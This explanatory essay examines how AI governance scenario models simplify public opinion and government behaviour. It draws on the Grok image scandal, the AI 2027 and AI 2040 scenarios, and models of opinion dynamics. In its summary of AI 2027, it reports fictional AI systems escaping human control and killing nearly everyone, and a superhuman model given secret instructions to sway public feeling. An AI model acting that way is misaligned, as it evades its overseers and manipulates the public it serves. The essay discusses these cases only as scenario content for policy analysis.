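# How far AI governance scenarios can simplify public opinion and state behaviour

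## What the models leave out, and what makes a simplification acceptable

AI governance scenarios, or scenario models, set out explicitly how AI systems might cause harm or alarm, how the public might react and how governments might respond. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote its scenario as a set of equations. Other groups ask people to play governments and companies, or simulate them with software. People use these models to estimate the likelihood of future regulation, compare policies and rehearse emergencies.

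Nearly all the models reduce the public to one number, such as a level of concern, and the state to one decision-maker who acts on that number. Modellers cannot avoid simplifications like these, and comparing a model with a real case makes it easier to tell which are harmless and which determine the result.

### From an incident to a law

In the usual chain, an AI system causes harm, journalists cover it, the public grows concerned, politicians come under pressure, a legislature passes a law, and developers change what they build. In January 2026, a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, triggered most of these steps within two weeks. Users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit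 Grok's AI image generation*).

A modeller first has to quantify the incident. Equations tend to use a smooth quantity, such as harm per month, but the Grok scandal came as a burst. A count of images also leaves out who was targeted, which was part of what made the scandal news. The targets included children and, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example*, the mother of one of Musk's children.

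The next step is from coverage to concern. YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* reports that 73% of Britons had an unfavourable view of Musk and 13% a favourable one, about the same as in the previous September. Views of X had also barely changed. A modeller who used those figures to track opinion would conclude that nothing had happened.

Yet politicians acted at once. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised new criminal offences on 12 January, and the US Senate passed a bill on 13 January. Ipsos (2026) found that the British public favoured making such images illegal, but it conducted its interviews from 16 to 19 January, after both decisions. Politicians may have anticipated the public's anger, reacted to the news itself, or seen an opening for a measure they already wanted. A model with a single arrow from opinion to policy does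 not distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different predictions about the next scandal.

The step from pressure to law went differently in the two countries. In Britain, an act of 2025 already contained the offence but set no date for bringing it into force, according to RUSI's *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*. In the United States, the Senate approved the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Senate passes bill targeting nonconsensual deepfake images* (2026) adds that the Senate had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Ten months later, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) described the new bill as stalled in the House too.

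The last link in the chain came out of order, because X acted without waiting for a new law. It restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it would block all users from undressing real people in images (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, 2026). A scenario model in which developers change course only after legislation would have missed the first change.

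### Four simplifications of the public

The most common simplification is to reduce public opinion to a single average. An average concern of 50 out of 100 can mean that everyone is mildly worried, or that half the population is alarmed and the other half indifferent. The alarmed half will write letters and join campaigns, which a mildly worried country may not do. Even on Grok, the average obscured a division between women and men, who gave Ipsos different answers on whether social media companies do enough to protect adults.

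Many models also leave out salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Most people can oppose something for years without it affecting a vote. Salience may be what changed in January 2026 while views of Musk and X stayed flat, but the YouGov figures are not enough to establish that.

Leaving out parties is harmless when they agree, as they did in the Senate on the DEFIANCE Act, which had sponsors from both parties. But it matters when they disagree. If two parties are the same size, and a law is favoured by 90% of one party's voters and 20% of the other's, average support is 55%, but whether the government acts depends largely on which party holds power.

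Another simplification is to treat salience as changing smoothly. Suppose a government acts only when salience passes 50 on a scale of 100, and salience over three months is 10, 10 and 70. The government acts in the third month, but a modeller who uses the average, 30, will forecast no action. If each extra point of salience added the same amount of pressure, the average would give the right total. The modeller therefore has to know how the government responds to salience to judge whether smoothing is safe.

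### Four simplifications of the state

The United States did not act as a unitary state, meaning one decision-maker with one set of aims, in its response to Grok. According to Garcia in *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*, the Pentagon announced in December that it would add Grok to its "AI arsenal". A few weeks later, the Senate voted to let people sue over images of the kind Grok was making. Other governments also responded differently from one another, so one generic government could not represent them all. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok, the British regulator opened an investigation, and the European Commission signalled a review.

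Veto points are bodies or stages, such as a court or a second chamber, that can stop a policy. A model that leaves them out overstates the chance that a bill becomes law. If a bill must clear three stages and has a 70% chance at each, independently of the others, its chance of becoming law is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A modeller who treats the state as a single actor would put the chance at 70%. A bill can stall even when a chamber's leader says he supports it. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told Garcia he was "certainly in favor" of the DEFIANCE Act, but it stalled in the House.

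Delay is easy to overlook because the news covers the passing of a law but rarely its start date. The British offence had been enacted but was not in force. In a scenario where AI advances quickly, a year between vote and enforcement can matter more than the vote.

The remaining simplification is full capacity, the assumption that a government's decisions are always carried out. In practice, governments need people who can check whether companies comply. Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times that the day after X announced it had blocked users from undressing people in images, journalists at The Verge could still do so, and that a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics could do so on Grok's separate website. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's announcement but kept its investigation open.

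### How to test a model against the record

Five terms recur whenever someone checks a scenario model, and one toy example can carry them all. Suppose the chance of a new AI law in a given year is

p = k × s,

where s is the share of people who name AI among the country's most important problems (a rough measure of salience) and k is a constant for the strength of the political response. The numbers below are invented.

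**Calibration** means setting a model's numbers so that its output matches observed data. If s averaged 10% over ten years and the legislature passed AI laws in two of them, the modeller sets k at 2, because 2 × 0.10 gives 0.20, the share of years in which AI laws passed.

A **hindcast** runs the model over a past period and compares its output with what happened. With k at 2, the model assigns a 40% chance of a law to a year when s reached 20%, and a 10% chance to a year when s was 5%. The modeller then checks whether the two laws passed in years when s was high. A good match is only weak evidence for the model, because the modeller used the same ten years to set k.

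In a **held-out test**, the modeller keeps k at 2 and forecasts cases not used to build or calibrate the model, such as the following decade or another country.

The **base rate** is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, and it is the simplest forecast to compare with the model's. Here it is two years in ten, so a forecaster who knows nothing else gives every year a 20% chance of a law. Over two held-out years, one with a law and one without, the base rate's average squared error is (0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.34, where lower is better. If s was 30% in the year of the law and 5% in the other, the model's forecasts were 60% and 10%, and its error is 0.085. Had the law come in the year when s was 5% instead, the model's error would have been 0.585, worse than the base rate's. In practice, two years would be too few to prove anything. Choosing the class takes judgement. For the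 DEFIANCE Act, the class of closest precedents had only one member, the 2024 bill, and up to November it was a better guide than the Speaker's word.

**Sensitivity analysis** means changing a model's assumptions, one at a time or together, to see whether its conclusion changes. With s at 10%, raising k from 1 to 4 raises the chance of a law from 10% to 40%. Any exact probability therefore depends on k, but the claim that higher salience makes a law more likely holds for every positive k.

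### Friedman's test and Levins's test

Economists have long disagreed about whether unrealistic assumptions matter at all. Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. In his view, the decisive test was "whether the hypothesis works for the phenomena it purports to explain". By that test, a modeller may treat the US government as one person as long as the forecasts are accurate.

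Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, replies to Friedman by comparing a model to a used car. Even if a buyer wants only a car that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, it is worth looking under the hood as well as taking a road test, because the test samples only a small part of the car's future performance. The inspection is especially useful when the buyer means to use the car in new circumstances. Some faults will not matter, such as a broken air-conditioner in Alaska, so the mechanic has to judge each part by the job it must do. Hausman does not offer this as the best reading of Friedman's whole position, and grants that Friedman left assumptions some role in indirect tests. Still, the objection applies strongly to AI governance, where almost every use is a new circumstance and a model that fits past laws on cars or medicines has been tested only under different conditions.

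The biologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that no model can be as general, realistic and precise as its maker would like. The maker has to sacrifice something, and which sacrifice is acceptable depends on the question. Early geneticists treated the environment as constant, though they knew it was not, because they were asking whether weak natural selection could produce evolutionary change at all. Selection that varies between two strengths has an effect somewhere between the effects of each, so the variation could not change the answer.

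To check whether a result comes from the subject or from a model's simplifications, Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. He called a result they agree on a "robust theorem" and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. The same result followed from a model with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with explicit genetics.

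He contrasted it with a fragile result. The standard equation for population growth is dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support. From this one can derive that fast-breeding species have smaller populations on average, because a high r also speeds the crash whenever the population overshoots K. That result is a quirk of the formula, and one reasonable addition can reverse it. With a term added for deaths from predators, −px, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

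Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that using agreement among models as evidence confirms a claim without any new observation and works only in unusual conditions; Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defends a revised version of the method. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement feels more convincing than it should. If several bathroom scales from different makers show the same weight, they are probably right, because the actual weight causes each reading. Facts about the world do not cause the outputs of several models in this way. If five scenario models all omit the second chamber of a legislature, that omission may well lead them all to predict that a law will pass.

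### A working standard

Friedman's test judges a model by its predictions, so it requires a track record, which scenario models of advanced AI mostly lack. Levins's test can be used without one, because it checks whether models with different simplifications reach the same result. However, models that share a mistake can all pass it. Each test partly makes up for the other's weakness, which suggests using both.

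- **The substitution test:** the conclusion survives when a defensible rival replaces the simplification.
- **The base-rate test:** the model forecasts held-out cases better than the base rate does.

A rival assumption is defensible if an informed critic could hold it on the evidence. Treating the state as three stages instead of a single actor meets that test. In the earlier example, this change cut the chance of a law from 70% to 34%. That overturns the conclusion that a law is more likely than not, but a law is still more likely if support rises at every stage. The single-actor simplification is therefore acceptable for the second claim but not the first, so it makes little sense to call a model realistic or unrealistic as a whole.

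How much of the standard applies depends on what the model is for. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should assess whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, given who will use it, how, and in what circumstances. A model's past success at one purpose may be weak evidence that it will suit another.

Giving probabilities is the most demanding use. If someone forecasts a 40% chance of a licensing law by 2028, the number itself has to be right, not just the direction. The model therefore has to pass both tests, and the substitution test has to leave the figure roughly unchanged.

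A model can be less accurate if it only has to rank policies. Parker's example is a computer model that Dutch researchers used to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. It had to be accurate enough to rank the options and fast enough to run many of them within a five-year planning programme. Errors that affect every option equally don't change the ranking. If a modeller overstates the odds of two AI policies by 20 points each, the better one still comes first. But suppose one policy needs a new statute and the other only needs a regulator to use powers it already holds, as Ofcom did against X. Leaving out veto points then overstates only the statute's odds, which can reverse the ranking. When a model is used for ranking, the substitution test should target simplifications that affect the options unequally, and the held-out test should check whether the model ranked past policies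 correctly.

Scenarios used to rehearse a crisis must meet a different standard. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues, without data, that simulations of AI regulation are valuable for exposing side effects and adaptive responses, not for prediction. A tabletop exercise, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined emergency, can be useful even if its plot is improbable, so failing to beat a base rate does not count against it. Its simplifications still matter, because officials who rehearse with a unitary state, no delays and full capacity never practise for a stalled bill or for a company whose announced fix does not work. Designers can test an exercise on held-out cases by checking whether the problems players meet also occur in real crises that the design did not draw on. The share of exercises in which an outcome occurs should not be treated as its probability.

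## How AI 2027 and AI 2040 treat voters and governments

The two best-known written scenarios come from overlapping teams. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research and then escape human control. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2040* in July 2026. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, until 2040.

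*AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so it has to predict correctly how voters and governments will behave. *AI 2040* is a recommendation and can assume some of that behaviour, though much of the argument about the scenario is over how much it can assume.

### Public opinion in AI 2027

Most of *AI 2027* concerns technology and the rivalry with China, but the public comes up repeatedly. In October 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, so each of the later rows below belongs to one of the two.

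| Date in the story | The public | The government |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 protest in Washington | The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| July 2027 | 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, a net approval of −35 | The President ignores rival companies' calls for rules to slow OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | Net approval falls towards −40 | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, then turns to the arms race |
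| October 2027 | A leaked memo about a dangerous model causes a backlash, and 20% name AI as the country's most important problem | Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain |
| November 2027 (race) | Most Americans support negotiating with China | The President rejects a pause |
| Late 2027 (slowdown) | The mood turns further against AI, though people disagree about what is wrong | Congress passes payments for displaced workers |
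| March 2028 (slowdown) | Most voters want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 | Every presidential candidate promises a safety net, toughness on OpenBrain and some way of beating China |
| July 2028 (slowdown) | The public favours a deal with China and celebrates when it comes | The two governments agree a treaty, and the Vice President's poll numbers recover |

AI 2027 includes salience, or how highly the public ranks an issue, which many scenario models leave out. In July 2027, a clear majority dislikes OpenBrain, but the government leaves the company alone. In August, officials know that AI is deeply unpopular. They spend money on the people it hurts but continue development because they believe they would otherwise lose to China. The White House takes a share of control over the company only in October, when one in five Americans considers AI the country's most important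 problem. The scenario implies that public disapproval is enough to bring compensation, but that the public gains a say over the technology only if the issue is also salient.

AI 2027 doesn't isolate that rule, though, because the memo that alarms the public also alarms officials, who were already nervous about the speed of progress. The scenario gives three motives for the new committee: fear that the AI has goals of its own, fear of a private company with too much power, and ordinary concerns such as job loss. Voters clearly share the third, but officials could have reached the first two without them. As with the Grok scandal, a reader can't tell whether the White House would have acted if the memo had reached it privately.

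In AI 2027, officials' priorities also change independently of the public's. In February 2027, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's priority list because a new model is good at cyberwarfare, even though the public doesn't yet know what that model can do.

*AI 2027* gives different parts of the American state, including Congress, the opposition party and the Pentagon, different aims, but very little stops the White House. Before the story splits, only OpenBrain's own staff make it back down, when their protests save the chief executive's job. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to shut down five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a note that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies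 resisted, and avoids the problem by having their leaders accept posts in the merged project instead of suing. That could happen, but a scenario in which one of them sued would also be defensible, and its government would act much more slowly.

### The vote that divides the endings

The two endings of AI 2027 diverge when the oversight committee votes on whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4, the model in the leaked memo. The committee consists of OpenBrain's leaders and government representatives. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans keep control.

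Public anger is the same in both endings until the committee votes, since the leak, the subpoenas and the 20% all come earlier. AI 2027 attributes the vote in the slowdown ending to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears, but the same pressure fails to persuade the committee in the race ending. In this model, public opinion can tip a close vote but doesn't determine the result. The closeness of the vote is itself an assumption of the scenario, and one ending becomes the other if two members switch sides.

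AI 2027 began with the race ending, as the more plausible one, and its other ending came from looking for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. This is a reasonable way to explore what might happen, but it doesn't estimate how much public pressure matters, because nobody varied the pressure while holding the rest of the story fixed. The choice of decision-maker also matters, because a committee partly made up of company executives has less reason to heed voters than a legislature facing an election. Readers therefore shouldn't conclude from the race ending that public opposition would fail to stop such a race.

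After the vote, policy starts to shape public opinion. In AI 2027's race ending, AI advisers handle the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs, and the few who remain suspicious look like cranks. In the slowdown ending, the government releases a superhuman model with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. Models in which opinion affects policy but policy never affects opinion leave this out. The later polls in the story are also hard to interpret, because the government's AI policy has by then influenced how much people approve of it.

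### The authors' forecasting record

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team also cites its forecasting record. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. By the team's account, it got many things wrong but correctly predicted AI systems that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, credits that scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with foreseeing how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026.

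This list is impressive, although the forecasters and their colleagues drew it up after the event, and it is mostly about technology. The main successful political prediction was of the chip controls, which the executive branch could impose as a national security measure without a vote in Congress. That success is weak evidence that Kokotajlo can predict what voters will get from a legislature.

Kokotajlo has said that his 2021 scenario overestimated the effects of AI-powered persuasion, and that *AI 2027* underestimated the revenue of AI companies. The first error matters here because both endings of *AI 2027* rely on AI's influence on public opinion after the vote. A much more capable AI might still be far more persuasive, but readers have reason to trust the scenario less on this subject than on computing power.

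The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for the main breakthroughs, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved the median back another year and a half. A test of their political forecast should therefore check the order of events rather than the dates. If there is no backlash in October 2027 because the model expected to provoke it doesn't exist yet, that counts against the technology forecast and leaves the political one untested.

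### Why AI 2040 is a recommendation

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, a year before companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research. AI companies make their research public, which lets dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country also leaves its data centres vulnerable to destruction by the other, an arrangement *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction.

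The AI Futures Project writes that AI 2040 is not its best guess about the future. Its launch post describes the scenario as what should happen, and as plausible enough to aim for. The project recommends that governments carry out the plan, and predicts only the effects it expects if they do.

*AI 2040* idealises American politics after the deal as well as before it. Alexander, who also wrote parts of it, explains that America in this story makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when that serves its interests. Presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 fall between the deal and the last year of the plan, and the predicted effects depend on the winners of both continuing to choose well.

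### From alarm to a treaty

In *AI 2040*, public alarm appears in a presidential campaign. Both candidates "keep getting asked what they'll do about AI" and try out increasingly dramatic ideas, according to a line quoted by a reader who commented on the launch post. Alexander writes that a series of "Mythos moments", a reference to Anthropic's powerful model Claude Mythos, then convinces the US government that events are spiralling out of control. Analysts warn that China will carry on if America slows down alone, so the government seeks a joint regime with China.

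In this account, voters put AI on the agenda, but frightened officials choose the treaty. Kokotajlo appears to agree. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report, he expects a US president to panic about AI one day, and he wants ideas like Plan A to be in public debate by then.

The reader who quoted the campaign line doubts that the panic would lead to a treaty. The reader thinks politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and will connect them only if they first accept the AI safety community's picture of a race to superintelligence. If AI becomes the most salient issue in a campaign, candidates will try to outdo one another, and a promise to take over the AI companies is simpler and more dramatic than a treaty. The same degree of public alarm could produce nationalisation, a treaty or a ban on new data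 centres, so a model that represents the public only by its level of concern can't be used to predict which will happen.

### The odds of Plan A

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual AI 2040 authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) gives the same range for Plan A, and reports that the authors consider a different American response, Plan D, the most likely at 25–50%. A podcast summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the higher figures.

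If the 3–15% refers only to reaching an agreement, the chance of reaching one that is still intact ten years later is roughly 2–8%. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, and defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse.

Odds this low don't refute a recommendation, but *AI 2040* shouldn't be cited as evidence that public alarm will lead to a treaty, since it rates that outcome as unlikely.

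### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project chose a story over a policy paper because of a method it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone who favours a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible account of it succeeding. The policy's flaws show up where the story becomes hard to believe or the policy has unwelcome side effects. The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail this test, and that few people attempt it because it is likely to embarrass their own side. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, published the day after the launch, asks other people to do the same for rival plans, none of which anyone has publicly worked out in comparable depth.

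Writing a proposal as a story forces an author to say who acts and when. But one plausible story shows only that the proposal could succeed. It doesn't pass the substitution test, because the authors choose both the policy and the world in which it succeeds.

Dave Friedman, who writes a newsletter, argues that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. He thinks the scenario treats disagreement as ignorance, so leaders change their minds once they understand the danger. Chinese leaders might understand it and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

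Even when the United States and China share a fear, they have opposed interests over the terms of a deal. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. A deal that preserved America's lead would be easier for the United States to accept and harder for China. Monitoring can detect violations, but it can't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement.

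Friedman criticises *AI 2040* for treating the government as a single actor, with an alarmed president who quickly directs private laboratories, reorganises their computing power and commits the country for a decade. In reality, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, individual states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent.

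Friedman also objects to treating state capacity as a general resource that governments can apply to any task once they are frightened enough. Capacity varies by task. China is good at directing firms and allocating land and power, but poorly suited to independent audits of projects with military links. America has stronger legal institutions but much less ability to direct industry. Friedman argues that Plan A treats each country as if it had the strengths of both.

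According to the podcast summary, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and the initial monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars. This answers the objection that inspection would be too expensive for governments, but leaves open who would have the legal authority to order it. Friedman also notes that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track.

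The dispute is about what the scenario is for. It is useful for studying the problems a deal would face once it existed, including the estimate that the deal might well decay. It is less useful for deciding whether to put political effort into a treaty or into something smaller, because that decision requires an account of how the treaty comes about, and Friedman is right that the scrutiny is weakest there. His alternative starts with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader.

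### Domestic politics and the race with China

Another critic was a consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of *AI 2040* and then asked to state any remaining objections publicly. One objection was that an optimistic forecast blurs what the authors want with what they expect. If the forecast has humanity hand control to AI in 2040, a reader can't tell whether the authors welcome that date or merely think nothing slower is feasible.

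The consultant mainly argues that domestic conflict will matter more than the race between America and China. Well before superintelligence, AI will disrupt politics inside both countries and make their leaders cautious. In America, Republicans fear that AI will censor them, as they believe social media companies did, while Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires. In China, leaders worry about keeping control of the population. The consultant points out that civil rights and Vietnam divided Americans even at the height of the Cold War, and that the country raced far less hard than a united one could have. A treaty would last longer if it grew out of regulation that each country had already adopted for its own reasons.

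The critic adds that scenarios can help bring about what they describe. If influential writers treat a race as the default, trusting the other side starts to look naive. People in power do read these scenarios. tportal reports that US Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027* and was worried by it. Ordinary hindcasts don't have this problem, because past governments could not have read the model.

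The Cold War comparison shows that domestic issues can draw attention away from a foreign rivalry, but not that these issues will make leaders careful with AI. A government that fears its opponents may want powerful AI sooner, to use against them, and the consultant concedes that AI could strengthen the state's control in China.

Kokotajlo replied that he had sympathy for the criticisms, but he denied that the team had assumed a sudden leap in AI capabilities without enough thought. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped people with more political skill would build on the plan. The team has since moved some way towards its critics. Timewell reports that it published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026, and that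 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

### The politics of 2026

*AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, so December 2026 is a fair time for a first comparison.

AI 2027 and AI 2040 were right that AI would be unpopular. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If a scenario claims only that the public is worried,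 a single national figure currently leaves out little.

None of these questions measures salience, however, so the polls on concern don't support the most important number in *AI 2027*, the 20% who name AI as the country's biggest problem.

Local votes are better evidence that people will act. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Capital B, November 2026). Places that hold such a vote are probably more hostile to data centres than average. People who had come to vote for other offices could also answer the question with no extra effort, although somebody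 had to organise the 41 campaigns.

These votes challenge both scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the public puts pressure on Washington, and local governments have no say in where OpenBrain builds. Real voters have found a way to obstruct AI without the president or an act of Congress. Their stated reasons, which include electricity bills, water use and air pollution, have little to do with rogue AI or China. Those reasons fit the consultant's view that domestic concerns come first, and the votes fit Friedman's point that states and localities have their own powers.

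The White House has behaved much as *AI 2027* suggests it would, making arrangements directly with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. In the scenario, OpenBrain's oversight committee was also created by contract rather than statute. But the real accord covers six rivals instead of one dominant company, did not follow a leaked memo, and gives officials no seat in any company's management.

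Congress has so far done less than the polls might suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two come from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff, and the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. Majorities of voters in both parties think AI is moving too fast, but the politicians who sponsor bills have not shown the same agreement across parties. Averaging the parties together is therefore a more reliable way to describe public opinion than to predict legislation.

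The time a law takes to come into force may matter more than either scenario allows for. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress had passed such a law in October 2027, the month of the leak in *AI 2027*, most of it would have started in April 2029. That would be too late to help in the race ending, where humans could plausibly have kept control only until December 2027. Such a law could still work on the slower schedule of *AI 2040*, because if it passed in January 2027, most of it would be in force by the middle of 2028, before the treaty. Voluntary commitments take effect faster, and the accord's deadline for auditors comes about three months after signing, but a company can abandon them.

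There is little evidence yet on the prospects for a treaty. Semafor notes that China's top diplomat has spoken of speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, which is far less than opening Chinese laboratories to inspection. In America, alarm has so far produced local restrictions, voluntary commitments and draft domestic laws. This is closer to the gradual route that Friedman and the consultant prefer, but it doesn't refute *AI 2040*, which favours something like Plan A soon, gives it low odds, and sets the deal in 2029.

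It also remains untested whether a dangerous model would suddenly make AI matter more to voters, and how the White House would respond if it did. The 2028 presidential campaign should provide evidence on the narrower question of whether candidates facing voters worried about AI start talking about a deal with China, or about jobs, electricity bills and AI companies.

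## Mathematical models of how opinions form

*AI 2027* gives polling figures at several dates but no rule for how opinion changes between them. Researchers have been writing such rules since the 1950s. Four well-known families of model differ mainly in whom people respond to: everyone they trust, only people with similar views, people already taking part, or political leaders.

### Averaging other people's views

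The statistician Morris DeGroot published a very simple rule in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and in every round each person replaces it with a weighted average of the whole group's opinions, including their own:

x_i(t+1) = a_i1 x_1(t) + a_i2 x_2(t) + … + a_in x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and a_ij is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion. The weights are fixed and non-negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

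Suppose three people rate their concern about AI at 20, 20 and 80, an average of 40. If each person gives all three ratings equal weight, they agree on 40 after one round. Now suppose the third person is a broadcaster who listens to nobody, while the other two split their weight evenly between their own view and the broadcaster's. Those two move to 50, then 65, then 72.5, and keep getting closer to 80. The group's average therefore approaches 80, double its starting value, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The average is certain to stay the same only when the weights each person receives, like the weights each person gives, add up to 1, so that nobody has more influence than anyone else.

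Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give the condition for DeGroot's rule to end in agreement: any two people must eventually give some weight, directly or through others, to the same third person. Most connected groups meet this condition, so under the rule they would come to agree, but real societies go on disagreeing.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the rule so that people hold on to part of their starting view. Person i's new opinion is g_i times the starting opinion plus (1 − g_i) times DeGroot's average, where g_i measures stubbornness from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. The four still disagree, but their average rises from 52.5 to 67.5, largely because the others take account of the person who starts at 75, who ignores them.

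How quickly people stop listening also affects whether they agree. Hegselmann and Krause describe a pair in which one person never changes their opinion and the other gives that opinion less weight each round. If the weight shrinks as 1/t, starting in round 2, the two still end up agreeing, but if it shrinks as 1/t², the second person moves only halfway to the first person's opinion.

### Listening only to similar views

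In bounded confidence models, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, had people meet in random pairs and move towards each other only if their opinions differed by less than a set tolerance. In Hegselmann and Krause's version everyone moves at once:

x_i(t+1) = the average of all x_j(t) for which |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε

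where ε is the tolerance. The rule looks like DeGroot's, except that the weights now change as opinions do.

Six people are enough to show the effect. The table follows the same starting opinions under a narrow and a wide tolerance.

| Round | Tolerance of 20 | Tolerance of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 10, 45, 55, 90, 100 | 0, 10, 45, 55, 90, 100 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 50, 50, 95, 95 | 18.3, 27.5, 40, 60, 72.5, 81.7 |
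| 2 | No change | 36.5, 43.7, 50, 50, 56.3, 63.5 |
| 3 | No change | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 |

The narrow tolerance produces three camps and the wide one produces one, but the average opinion is 50 in every round of both. If everyone with an opinion above 80 campaigns for an AI law, a third of people will campaign under the narrow tolerance and nobody will under the wide one.

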